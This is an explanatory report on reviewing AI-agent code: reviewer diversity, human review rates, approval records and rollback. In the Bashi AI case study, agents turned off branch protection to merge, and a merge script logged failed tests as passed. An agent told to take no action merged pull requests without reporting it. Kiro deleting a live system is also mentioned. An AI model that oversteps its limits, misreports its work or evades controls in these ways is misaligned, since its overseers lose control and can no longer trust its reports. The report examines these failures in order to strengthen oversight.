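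Starting a fresh session is the easiest of these, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models wrote clearly better tests when they had not seen the faulty code. But a reviewer has to see the code. Song planted 150 errors in ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, and had the same model review them. Starting a new session raised its combined score for precision and recall only from 27.1 to 28.6 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new session also lacked the original request, which may have lowered its score.

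Changing the model seems to help more. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, each in a fresh session, together found 56.7 percent of the planted errors, while two by Claude found 42.7 percent. Song's counts imply a correlation of about 0.3 between the two models' misses. The pair missed 43 percent of the errors, compared with the 36 percent that independent reviewers with the same individual scores would have missed.

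Some of that gain may come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer, since two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. The mixed pair in the headline result was also one of the luckier combinations of runs. On the ten pieces of code, a fresh session of Claude scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4. A different model can also make new kinds of mistakes. Outside reviewers sometimes wrongly reported that a tool or feature didn't exist, perhaps because it wasn't in their training data. Small, cheap models from another company were no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so a company that wants a second model should choose a strong one.

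Running the code gives the reviewer evidence that doesn't come from a model. If the reviewer places a £50 order and sees a shipping charge, that result doesn't depend on how either agent reads the condition. The reviewer still has to think of trying £50 and know that the order should ship free. If it reruns the author's tests, it will repeat the author's mistake.

In another of Dong's experiments, a model and an ordinary program that follows fixed rules both looked for planted faults in 140 scientific datasets. The program, whose rules came from the data's documentation, flagged 92 datasets and the model flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, close to the 114 expected if their misses had been completely independent. The correlation between their misses works out at less than 0.1, far lower than for Song's two models. The comparison with Song is rough because the tasks were different, but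 there is good reason to expect a low correlation, since a fixed rule and a language model fail for unrelated reasons.

The same thing happened with scientific reports. A program that traced each reported number to its source caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own data. It caught none of the 25 in which the report and the data were wrong in the same way, but the model flagged 23 of those.

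The shop is therefore better off with a fixed check and an AI reviewer than with two AI reviewers. An automatic test could run on every change, logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice, while a strong model from a second company reads the code alongside the ticket. Both could still miss the misread ticket, because the second model reads the same ambiguous wording and the test covers only who can see the invoice.

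The AI author must also be unable to bypass the reviewer. Dong's system will not run if the author and reviewer come from the same company. A fixed program computes the verdict, and a failed mechanical check blocks the change whatever the model concludes. The system also alerts the reviewer if the author deletes a test condition while making repairs. A company can copy most of this with ordinary platform settings, as long as the reviewer's instructions are stored where the author can't edit them.

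The shop can also measure the correlation itself, for example by planting 200 realistic defects in copies of old changes and sending the copies to both reviewers. If each misses 40, about 8 should get past both with independent misses, or 24 with a correlation of 0.5. If 24 or more get past both, the shop would do well to replace one reviewer with something that works differently.

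## What human reviewers catch in AI-written changes

People are the obvious choice for a reviewer that works differently from a language model, because they probably have different blind spots and some have talked to the customers. But they can only catch mistakes in the changes they read, and it is hard to tell how often they read them.

### How many changes people look at

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents on public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61 percent had no recorded review and another 23 percent had review comments only from AI agents, so 84 percent had no recorded human review.

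The researchers counted a pull request as unreviewed if it had no review comments. They would therefore count a change as unreviewed even if a maintainer had read every line, found nothing wrong and merged it. The count also seems to include pull requests that nobody merged, and a project loses little by not reviewing those.

The 84 percent figure also doesn't show that people neglect agents' work in particular. In projects where the researchers could compare the two, people took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of human-written ones. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failing check, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. Such an instruction doesn't show how closely, if at all, the person read the code.

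Of the projects that Agarwal and colleagues studied, 34 percent merged all of their agents' pull requests without human review in May 2025, but only 13 percent did by February 2026. Among projects that merge some changes unreviewed, the share of agents' changes merged without review was 69 percent for tests, 41 percent for refactoring and 25 percent for bug fixes. For human-written changes, the share was between 8 and 14 percent for every type.

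Agarwal and colleagues think projects are choosing which changes to review by how risky they seem, in effect sorting them into informal risk tiers. Putting tests in the lowest tier is questionable, because a test that nobody has read can lock in a mistake, as the test for the £50 order did.

Figures from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, seem to point the other way. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) reports that Faros tracked 22,000 developers and found that changes merged without review rose 31.3 percent. Faros has a commercial interest in such findings. Paddo takes the figure to mean that about a third more changes now reach production unread, but gives neither the starting rate nor the growth in total merges.

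At Meta, changes per developer rose 51 percent in a year. If total merges at Faros's customers grew that fast while unreviewed merges grew 31.3 percent, the unreviewed share would have fallen by about an eighth. Some companies, such as Vercel, also skip review on purpose for low-risk changes. paddo points out that the data don't link reviewed changes to later failures, so they can't be used to tell whether skipping review did any harm.

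### What reviewers found before agents

Older research on human review gives reason for modest expectations. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that most of the problems people fix during review concern evolvability, meaning how easy the code will be to understand and change later. These fixes are useful, but a reviewer who asks for a clearer variable name may not have checked that the code behaves correctly, for example whether a £50 order ships free.

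Review probably prevents some bugs too. Bavota and Russo (2015) cite research which found that parts of a program tended to need fewer fixes after release when a higher share of their changes had been reviewed. But careful teams may both review more and write better code, so it isn't clear how much of the difference the reviews caused.

Telling agents to split up their work may help reviewers less than expected, although reviewers generally do better on small changes. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), an experiment with 28 developers, splitting changes reduced false alarms but did not help the developers find more defects.

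Reviewers of agents' code seem to raise a similar mix of issues. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 19,450 comments on agents' pull requests, in which reviewers often raised documentation, code style and refactoring, as well as correctness, testing and security. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers read the code more closely or that it needed more work.

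### Experiments with known mistakes

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a suggested revision to it. The researchers knew which revisions were wrong, so they could measure what participants missed. They varied the code's complexity and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, but the label had no statistically supported effect.

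The first result is a problem for risk tiers, because the changes that a company relies on people to review are often the complicated ones, in which reviewers are most likely to accept a mistake. A risky change can also be simple, though, such as a one-line change to the login page.

The second result shows only how people respond to an "AI" label, because the experiment didn't test whether an AI's mistakes are harder to spot. They may be harder to spot because AI-written code tends to be tidy. One practitioner quoted by Agarwal and colleagues warns that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". In New Relic's survey, according to paddo, 94 percent of the managers rated AI-written code as better than human-written code at review, although most also reported more incidents later. This fits the worry, but the survey collected managers' impressions and didn't test anyone's reviewing.

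*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory study in which knowing that an AI wrote the code did help. The 28 participants could not reliably recognize AI-written code, but when they knew where the code came from, they searched and checked more and repaired it more successfully. This may be consistent with the larger experiment. Someone repairing code has to work through it anyway and so has time to act on any extra suspicion, whereas a reviewer can accept a suggestion with one click.

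There is some direct evidence that people who write code with AI trust it too much. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which 47 participants worked on security tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The assistants of that time were much weaker than today's agents, but the result still matters for review because the developer who prompted an agent is often the only person who examines its pull request, and may be the person most inclined to trust the agent's code.

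None of these experiments gave experienced reviewers whole pull requests from a current agent and counted how many known defects they found, so we have no good human figure to compare with the results for AI reviewers. METR's trial comes closest. Maintainers rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, which shows that people catch things tests miss. But a person at Vercel approved the redirect change that led to an incident, and Meta's experts apparently concluded that a human reviewer would have caught none of the incidents they examined.

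The shop could get its own figure by sending its engineers the same planted defects it uses to compare AI reviewers. It would have to mix them into the normal review queue, because people read more carefully when they know it's a test. It would also have to block those changes from merging, even if the engineers approve them.

### What reviewers say and what they do

Of the 239 practitioners in the October 2026 survey by Rahman and colleagues, 65 percent said they start with less trust in an AI-written change than in a human-written one, and 11 percent said they start with more. If part of an AI-written change was probably fine but they couldn't verify it in time, 44 percent said they would block approval until somebody resolved the question, compared with 19 percent for a human-written change.

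Reviewers also want different information before they start on an AI-written change. The survey asked respondents to pick the two most useful things an author can supply. For AI-written changes, they still chose a clear statement of intent most often, but the share fell from 70 to 48 percent. The share who wanted a summary of what the AI generated and what a person edited rose from 12 to 36 percent, and the share who wanted somebody to state that they can explain and maintain the change rose from 16 to 34 percent.

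Most of those who answered an open question said that AI-written changes are harder to approve. The most common reason, which 40 percent of them gave, was that the AI lacks context about the project or its business. Defenders of human approval say a person can supply this kind of context, but doing so takes effort. Respondents said they would give higher priority to running the code themselves if AI wrote it, and 21 percent would rewrite part of any complicated logic to check it, compared with 11 percent for human-written code.

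In their companion paper on the same survey, Rahman and colleagues report that respondents were willing to spend time on an AI-written change if it was limited in scope, came with evidence beyond the automated checks, and had a person behind it who would answer questions. Respondents did not reject changes merely because an AI wrote them. An analysis of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories found AI policies in 118, and about three quarters of those policies require human involvement.

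Respondents were describing their own behavior, and the survey's design may have exaggerated the differences they reported. They answered each question about human-written changes first and then about AI-written ones on the same page, which encourages people to contrast the two. In the experiment with 385 participants, however, an AI label alone did not measurably change what people accepted.

Review records suggest that people become less cautious about agent-written changes as they review more of them. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests by agents during 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the later half. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval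 of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may have improved, but they consider habituation the better explanation. They argue that reviewers who had simply learned to trust better code would still inspect it just as closely. The drop in comments is weak evidence that reviewers inspected the code less closely, because they would also write fewer comments if they found fewer problems. Practice could also explain the pattern, since many of these reviewers may have prompted the agents themselves and gradually learned which tasks to give them.

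A project can extend human review to every change while its reviewers look at each one less closely than before. The survey doesn't contradict this, because a reviewer can trust AI-written code less than a colleague's and still trust it more than she did six months ago.

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and showing them how their approval rates change, together with data on defects found later. Planting defects would test reviewers' attention more directly. If an engineer caught seven of the first ten planted defects but three of the latest ten, her attention has probably slipped, unless the later ones were harder to spot.

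### Who understands the code when it fails

Reading a change also teaches the reviewer how the code works, even when she finds nothing wrong. This second purpose of review is harder to measure, and much of the evidence is programmers' opinions. According to one source that Agarwal and colleagues collected, "When no human has deeply reviewed the logic, nobody owns it". They propose, as a theory for others to test, a vicious circle in which people who skim changes learn less about the code and so review later changes less well.

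Rahman and colleagues describe a similar risk, "understanding and ownership debt", which a team takes on when it merges code that nobody can explain or take responsibility for fixing. Naming an owner doesn't seem to be enough. Only about 13 percent of respondents listed a named maintenance owner among the most useful information, whether the change was written by AI or a human. Demand for a statement that somebody can explain the change was twice as high for AI-written changes as for human-written ones.

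Even careful review of AI-written code may spread less knowledge than review used to. When an AI had written a change, respondents ranked understanding its purpose and writing feedback lower, and running the code and checking its tests higher. That is a reasonable way to find defects, but it leaves less time for the conversations in which engineers learn from each other.

Engineers who don't review code know less about how it works, and a team notices this during an incident. Suppose the invoice page starts showing customers each other's invoices. An engineer who had reviewed the page might remember that the order history uses the same lookup, so hiding the invoice button won't stop the leak. An engineer who has never seen the code has to discover this while customers' data is still exposed.

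An agent can search the code faster than either of them, so the loss is smaller than it would have been a few years ago. But somebody still has to judge whether the agent's explanation is right and whether its proposed fix could make things worse. The code also doesn't show what the shop wanted the page to do. If the ticket was ambiguous and nobody discussed it, the agent may have to guess the intention again.

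*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a lasting record of who or what wrote each part of a change lets investigators ask whether a fault arose when the agent generated the code, when a person edited it, when the team combined it with other changes, or when something in the environment changed later. If that record exists only in the developer's editor, it may disappear before the merge.

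Long before agents, teams had code that nobody understood, usually because its author had left. The Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete picture of its codebase, but it also reports that the share of changes it reverts is falling. A company could measure how much the missing knowledge slows repairs by comparing repair times, for incidents of similar severity, between code that a current employee had reviewed and code that nobody had reviewed. The shop has too few incidents for that, but it could ask the invoice page's owner to find, without an agent's help, the line that checks whose invoice it is.

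## Whether an approval on record shows that anyone decided

If the shop looks up who approved the invoice page, it will find an account name, a version of the code, a verdict and a time. Auditors usually take such a record as evidence that a second person examined the change. This assumes that the account belongs to a person and that this person made the decision. When agents can write code, review it and click "approve", either assumption can be false and the record will look the same.

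### Three kinds of self-approval

In the simplest case, the author of a change is the only person who checks it. A developer prompts an agent, glances at the result and merges it. Some teams, including the Claude Code team, deliberately let the author be the only human involved. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests by agents with 6,618 by people, all from public projects. The account that opened the pull request also merged it in 77.5 percent of the agents' merged pull requests and 57.6 percent of the people's. A colleague may have approved some of these changes before they were merged, so the figures don't show how many had no second reviewer. Some projects also have only one active maintainer.

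An agent can also approve its own work, or the work of another agent that the same person controls. One of the shop's developers might have one agent write the invoice button and another approve it. If each agent has its own account, the platform counts them as two parties, even though one developer started both and may have written both sets of instructions.

Finally, an agent can approve a change through a person's account. This happens easily, often by accident, because an agent on a developer's computer can use the developer's login. Amazon's Kiro similarly had the permissions of the engineer operating it when it deleted a live system. An auditor who knows which agents belong to whom could spot the other kinds of self-approval by comparing names, but not this one, because the platform records it as an ordinary approval by a colleague.

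### 786 merges at Bashi AI

Bashi AI is a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyze borrowers' confidential financial documents. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026), by the startup's technical lead, examines the 786 pull requests the company merged in the twelve weeks to October 16, 2026. About 84 percent came from agents or showed signs of their work. The true share may be higher, because the company's two software engineers didn't always mark code that agents had helped them write.

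Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit because prospective clients wanted to know how it protected their documents. SOC 2 doesn't require a second person's approval, but the company chose to offer one as evidence. A change could be merged into the main branch only if an account other than the author's had approved it and the required tests had passed.

Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code at once. Some wrote code, one coordinated the work and merged it, and another reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. They all used Manji's account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection settings.

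From October 3, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding automated dependency updates, followed the rule. Each had an approval from a second account and a passing test run, both for the exact version merged. But for 71 of them, or 27 percent, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

| Only valid approval came from | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
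|---|---|---|
| An engineer's account | Technical lead's | 185 |
| An engineer's account | The other engineer's | 7 |
| The lead's account, used by an agent | An engineer's, with signs of agent work | 57 |
| The lead's account, used by an agent | An engineer's, without such signs | 14 |

In the 57 merges in the third row, an agent worked on the change and an agent submitted the approval, but GitHub's record showed two people agreeing.

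The agents were following the process as Manji intended. The approving session read the engineer's change, confirmed that the tests had passed on the latest version, and submitted the approval. Sometimes it was passing on a decision Manji had already made, and at other times Manji left the decision to a session instructed to review the change critically. Manji kept no record of which approvals were which. The saved session transcripts show that an agent submitted each approval, but not who decided to give it.

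The 71 merges therefore cannot all be counted as changes that no person judged. The number that went unjudged could be small or close to 71, and nobody can now find out.

The 192 approvals from the engineers' accounts are also uncertain evidence that anyone decided. One engineer told Manji that review agents read the code, ran the tests and drafted the review, and that the engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to post it. This engineer rated their agreement with having read and understood every changed line at 3 out of 5, and the other engineer rated theirs at 4. An engineer who checks an agent's findings makes a real decision, but may never look at the lines where the agent found nothing. Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so this description is the only evidence of how those approvals were made.

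GitHub also has no way to record a conditional approval. On October 16, the same engineer approved two agent-built changes on the condition that somebody fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both changes merged through Manji's account without the fix. The engineer should have requested changes instead, because a condition written in a comment doesn't stop an approved change from merging.

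By mid-October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached production, where Manji expects the auditor to look. Manji also expects the auditor to treat the approvals of these changes as the technical lead's own, and plans to disclose in the company's SOC 2 description that agents submitted them. The disclosure seems necessary, because a customer who reads that a second person approves changes would reasonably assume that a person submitted each approval.

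### Merges outside the rule

Manji used a program to confirm that the rule had held, rather than relying on GitHub's settings. The program checked every merge for an approval of the final version by another account and a successful run of the required test on that version, both before the merge. Checking 786 pull requests takes about a thousand requests to GitHub, so a company could easily repeat the check every week.

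The team started working under the rule on September 28, but the program found that 18 of the next 59 merges, in the days before October 3, lacked the evidence. Seventeen of those went into protected branches while protection was off, nearly all under a recorded emergency procedure for a security problem. Somebody approved 13 of the 17 changes later, but four were never approved. Agents' scripts turned protection off for a single merge and restored it right afterwards, so an auditor who checked the settings on an ordinary afternoon would have found them on. Every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session.

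On October 1, the team's log wrongly recorded four merges as having passed their tests. Three had failed the required test, and the fourth had merged before its test started. The merge script had read an overall status instead of the required test's result, and it was the only check left because protection was off. The four changes may have been harmless, since the failing test depended on the date and was also failing on the main branch.

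Two weeks later, an agent combined a chain of eight pull requests outside the protected branches. Agents at Bashi AI often split a large change this way, with each pull request building on the one before. An engineer had approved all eight within ten minutes, with a written review for each. The agent then merged seven of them into the one at the bottom in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the next pull request down, so six of the approvals no longer matched the code the agent merged. The tests on those six versions did not begin until 8 to 11 minutes afterwards.

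This broke no rule, and all the tests passed. Before the combined change reached the main branch, GitHub canceled the old approval, the engineer approved the new version, and the required test ran again. But the combined change affected 1,325 lines across 56 files, and the record can't show whether the engineer examined it as a whole or relied on having approved the parts. GitHub also lists the technical lead as the person who made all seven merges.

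Written instructions had already proved weak protection. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests, and the team found out from a routine query rather than from the agent's report. By October 8, the team had written 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were only text that a later agent might not receive.

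### How far one startup's experience goes

The 27 percent figure is a poor guide to other companies. Bashi AI is one company with three engineers, and the period without exceptions lasted two weeks. Manji studied his own team, managed the two engineers who answered the survey, chose which incidents to record, and used Claude to help analyze the data and draft the paper. Transcripts from before mid-September were gone because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days.

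The more important finding is that GitHub can't distinguish a person's click from an agent's when both use the same account. This would also be true at a company with 10,000 engineers, so it doesn't depend on the sample. Manji also had a commercial reason to make the company's controls look good, which makes the unflattering details easier to believe. Shared logins and badly written merge scripts caused the same problems before AI, as Manji acknowledges, but agents made those problems part of the daily routine.

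Public projects offer a much larger sample but less detail. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) classified 29,585 finished pull requests involving five AI coding tools by who started the work (a person or an agent) and who merged it (a person, an automated account or nobody). Agents started at least 96 percent of the pull requests with Cursor, Devin and Copilot, but automated accounts made only 54 of the merges across all five tools, or 0.24 percent. Chung and Hassan conclude that people still hold nearly all the authority to merge.

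Chung and Hassan then looked at each of the 54 cases. In 33, a person had reviewed the change before the automated account merged it, so the software was probably carrying out a human decision. The other 21 had no recorded review. The log would look the same whether a person had told the platform to merge once the tests passed or an agent had made the decision, so they treat 21 as the most that agents could have decided alone.

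That limit holds only for agents that act under their own names. Chung and Hassan identified agents by account type and words such as "bot" or "claude" in the account name, so an agent using a developer's login would count as a person. Between September 28 and October 16, Manji's account made 317 of Bashi AI's 332 merges (again without dependency updates). Agent sessions had issued or scheduled at least 286 of them, but Chung and Hassan's method would count all 317 as human.

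The 77.5 percent figure has the same problem. Yoshioka and colleagues used the same collection of agents' pull requests, in which automated accounts made almost none of the merges. So nearly all the accounts that merged their own agent-written pull requests must have looked like people's accounts, presumably because many agents work through the login of whoever prompted them. A person may well have clicked the button for most of those merges. The data are also fairly old. More than 90 percent of Chung and Hassan's pull requests date from April to September 2025, when agents had less freedom.

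Chung and Hassan also distinguish endorsement, which means that somebody clearly accepted a particular change, from accountability for the code afterwards. A team can be accountable for code that nobody endorsed. Bashi AI can hold its technical lead responsible for the 71 merges, but it can't claim that he judged each one.

### When Copilot's approval counts

GitHub now lets companies count an agent's approval the same as a person's, without the agent using a person's account. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, every Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, but this assessment has no effect on its own. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot submit an approval that counts towards the number a repository requires. The option is in public preview and is off by default. A company can forbid it everywhere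 or allow it only in some repositories, and a repository's administrators can limit it to certain file paths. New commits cancel Copilot's approval, as they do a person's under the same setting.

This record is less misleading than Bashi AI's because an auditor can see that Copilot approved the change. The shop could let Copilot approve changes to the help pages and require a person to approve changes to payments. But if a repository requires only one approval, Copilot's is enough, and a change could reach the main branch even if no one but its author has read it.

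According to GitHub, Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review so that developers can test new instructions before merging them. Whoever writes a change, human or agent, can therefore rewrite those instructions in the same pull request that Copilot will review. Administrators should at least keep the instruction files out of the paths that Copilot may approve.

GitHub is stricter when Copilot writes the code. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a developer asks Copilot for a change, that developer's approval doesn't count, and another reviewer has to approve it. The guides to the two features don't specify whether Copilot could be that reviewer. A company that objects to Copilot approving its own code should require approval from a named person.

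### Giving agents their own accounts

If Bashi AI's agents had used their own accounts, GitHub would have shown which approvals came from them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that every agent have a verifiable identity and narrow, expiring credentials that it can't pass on. GitHub already does part of this for Copilot by signing its commits and naming it as the author, with the person who started the task as co-author. Since March 2026, each commit has also included a permanent link to the log of the session that produced it, according to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026).

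However, giving the agent a separate account can create a new loophole. Once the agent is the official author, the developer who prompted it looks like an independent reviewer and may be able to approve the change. GitHub closes this loophole for Copilot with its special rule. GitLab, a competing platform, closes it by naming the developer as the author of the pull request, even though the agent has its own account. By default, GitLab blocks authors from approving their own changes, so the developer can't approve the agent's work. GitLab's *Composite identity* explains that, for compliance purposes, prompting an AI to write code is equivalent to writing it yourself.

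According to GitLab's developer guide to the same system, GitLab also limits such an agent to actions allowed for both its own account and the person's, and newer versions log its actions as done by the agent "on behalf of" that person. The log therefore identifies both the agent and the person. This doesn't cover scheduled tasks, because no person started them.

Standards for agents' accounts are still at an early stage. In a concept paper, NIST (2026) asked companies how they identify agents, audit them, and make sure that nobody can later deny an action. NIST's cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the replies and is still collecting comments (*Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

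Bashi AI hasn't tried separate accounts. Three days after the study ended, its agents were still using Manji's account, although Manji planned to change this before the audit.

### Deciding whose approval counts

On GitHub, an account that can open pull requests can also review them, so a new account for an agent can approve them from the start. Manji proposes letting agents comment and review freely, but counting only approvals from a list of people. GitHub has supported a version of this since February 2026. A company can require a set number of approvals from particular teams for particular files, according to GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026). If the shop's payments team contains only people, no agent's approval can satisfy the rule for payment code.

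A people-only list alone would not have helped Bashi AI, because the technical lead would have been on it and the agents were using his account. The company also has to take people's credentials away from the agents. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes systems in which an intermediary holds the credentials, checks each request and carries out only what the agent is allowed to do, so the agent never has a login to misuse. The company could also have approvers confirm each decision on a phone that no agent can operate. By the end of the study, Bashi AI had tried none of these three measures.

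### Keeping the settings out of reach

An agent that can switch off branch protection can merge code without anyone's approval. Manji recommends that only people be able to change these settings, and that the company log who changed what and why. Bashi AI left protection on from October 3, but Manji's account could still turn it off, and so could the agents using that account.

The Apache Software Foundation's *GitHub Apps* says that the foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, almost never grants outside apps certain permissions because they would give an app too much freedom to change its repositories. Companies should also restrict who can dismiss a review, because an agent might otherwise remove a colleague's objection. GitHub's *Restrict who can dismiss reviews in rulesets* (2026) describes a setting for this, added in July.

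A log of past settings matters because protection can lapse for as little as a few seconds. GitHub's *Repositories* (2025) says that customers on the enterprise plan get a history of rule changes. Bashi AI's cheaper plan gave it no access to the organization's audit log, so Manji had to piece the history together from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write. Under SLSA, a company that merges code while a control is off, even briefly, can claim continuous protection only from a later version onward. Each of Bashi AI's brief interruptions would have restarted that period of continuous protection.

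### Tying the approval to one version

OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* warns that an attacker could add dangerous code between the approval and the merge. GitHub's option to cancel old approvals guards against this. GitHub later extended the option to cases where the pull request is unchanged but its starting point in the shared code has changed, according to its *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023).

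Of these remedies, Bashi AI has properly tested only this one, and only on its main and production branches. From September 28, GitHub canceled 106 approvals on a quarter of the company's pull requests, and reviewers approved all but one of those again before the merge. In 29 of the 106 cases, the only change was an update from the main branch. One engineer described approving unchanged work again as "close to zero effort". The rule keeps unapproved code out, but it also gets reviewers used to clicking "approve" without reading. A company could reduce this habit by keeping an approval valid when the software can confirm that an update left the author's changes untouched, provided that the tests run again on the combined code.

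Bashi AI hasn't turned on a related option that requires approval of the latest version from someone other than the last person to push code. It did correct its merge script, which now reads the required test's result for the exact version it is merging.

### Recording the decision

Even an approval given from a person's own account for the right version doesn't show what the person examined. Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second "looks good to me" and a thorough review look identical in the log. Manji suggests that each company define what an approval means. It might mean that the approver read every line, or only that they checked the agents' findings and accepted the change. Bashi AI has no such record yet.

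Agents shouldn't write the approval record themselves. If an agent can type "approved on the technical lead's instructions" into a pull request, that sentence is only the agent's claim. Session logs, if they still exist, help an investigator reconstruct what an agent did, but at Bashi AI they weren't enough to establish who had made the decision.

It would also help to record separately whether the company wants the feature and whether this code is a good way to build it. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes a process for outside contributions in which people make these two decisions at different points. Zhang and Sun have so far only simulated it on seven old pull requests, and it would be too slow for small fixes.

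A simpler option for the invoice button would be for the product manager to confirm from her own account that customers should get the original invoice, and for an engineer to confirm that he had tried to open another customer's invoice and failed. Each confirmation would include the code version. If the button later showed today's prices, the shop could see that the product manager had decided which invoice customers should get and that the engineer had never checked the prices.

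## Whether rollback and monitoring can make up for missed defects

When the shop finds out that its invoice button shows today's prices, it can switch the button off within a minute. Many people who want fewer checks before release argue that if a company notices faults quickly and undoes them easily, a missed defect does little harm, so the company can accept missing a few more. The Claude Code team moved most of its review to machines and, according to Wang, also invested heavily in making mistakes fast and easy to undo.

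A rough formula shows what the argument depends on. The harm from a faulty release is about

r × h × (t₁ + t₂) + L,

where r is the number of people who run into the fault each minute, h is the harm to each of them, t₁ is the time until somebody notices, and t₂ is the time it takes to undo the change. L is any harm that happens all at once, such as the deletion of a database.

Suppose three customers a minute download a wrong invoice, and each one costs the shop £2 in support. If the shop notices after half an hour and switches the button off a minute later, it loses £186. If it notices after three days, it loses almost £26,000. Fast rollback therefore saves little when detection is slow, and neither fast rollback nor fast detection reduces L.

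### What each method restores

A revert restores the old source code, but it needs tests, a build and a deployment like any other change. Users keep running into the fault until the revert is deployed. A revert can also conflict with later changes to the same lines, and these conflicts arise sooner when agents merge hundreds of changes a day.

A version rollback puts an earlier build back on the servers. It is usually faster than a revert because the build already exists, and safer because it has already run under real traffic. But it also removes every other change in the newer version. If Tuesday's version contained both the invoice button and a fix for a security hole, going back to Monday's reopens the hole.

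Switching off a feature flag disables one feature, often within seconds, and leaves the rest of the version unchanged. This works only if the team put the new code behind a flag beforehand. paddo points out that adding a flag during an outage requires a deployment, which is what the team is trying to avoid.

A canary release keeps the old version running beside the new one, so engineers can switch everyone back. Its main benefit is that few users encounter a fault in the new version.

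All of these methods deal with code and don't undo the faulty version's changes to data. Changing a database's structure can even make the old code unusable. Suppose the shop's database has a column called `price`, and a new version uses `price_at_sale` instead. If the same release deletes the old column, Monday's version will fail as soon as it tries to use `price`, so the shop can't roll back.

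A staged database change avoids this by spreading the work over several releases. The shop first adds the new column and keeps the old one. The code then writes every new price to both columns, and a script copies the older prices across. Next, the code starts reading from the new column. The shop deletes the old column only after some weeks without trouble. Until then, both columns are up to date, so the shop can return to an earlier version. The process doesn't check the values, however, so if an agent's code wrongly writes today's price, the error goes into both columns.

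A rollback can take hours even when a working version is available. During the Azure outage of October 2025, Microsoft began restoring its "last known good" configuration at 17:40 UTC and declared the outage over at 00:05, almost six and a half hours later, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. Recovery took that long partly because Microsoft brought its worldwide network back in phases to keep it stable.

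That outage started with customer configuration rather than a code release, as did several others that paddo reviews. At Cloudflare in November 2025, a change to database permissions caused a query to return duplicate rows, which made a file too large for the program that read it and crashed the program. The crash also required a software defect, but the change that triggered it never went through the code pipeline. Restoring an earlier version of the code would not have helped a company that could roll back nothing else.

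### What a canary can detect

A canary release is also a small experiment. The shop sends some requests to the new version, the same number to a group of servers running the old one, and compares how many end in an error. Some errors occur anyway, so the shop needs enough requests to tell a real increase from bad luck. The usual estimate of the number of requests per version is

n = 16·p(1 − p)/d²,

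where p is the average of the two error rates and d is the difference between them.

The 16 comes from choosing to limit false alarms to 5 percent and to catch a real increase 80 percent of the time. With n requests per version, chance alone makes the measured difference vary with a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). To limit false alarms, the shop ignores differences smaller than 1.96 standard deviations. To catch a real increase often enough, the true difference d has to be another 0.84 standard deviations larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting d equal to 2.8 standard deviations and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/d², or about 16p(1 − p)/d².

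If the error rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, p is 0.0015, d is 0.001, and the shop needs about 24,000 requests per version. If each version gets 10 requests a second, that takes 40 minutes.

| Error rate, old version | Error rate, new version | Requests per version | Time at 10 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2,400 | 4 minutes |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 24,000 | 40 minutes |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 240,000 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
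| 0.001% | 0.002% | 2.4 million | Almost 3 days |
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.7 million | Almost 2 days |

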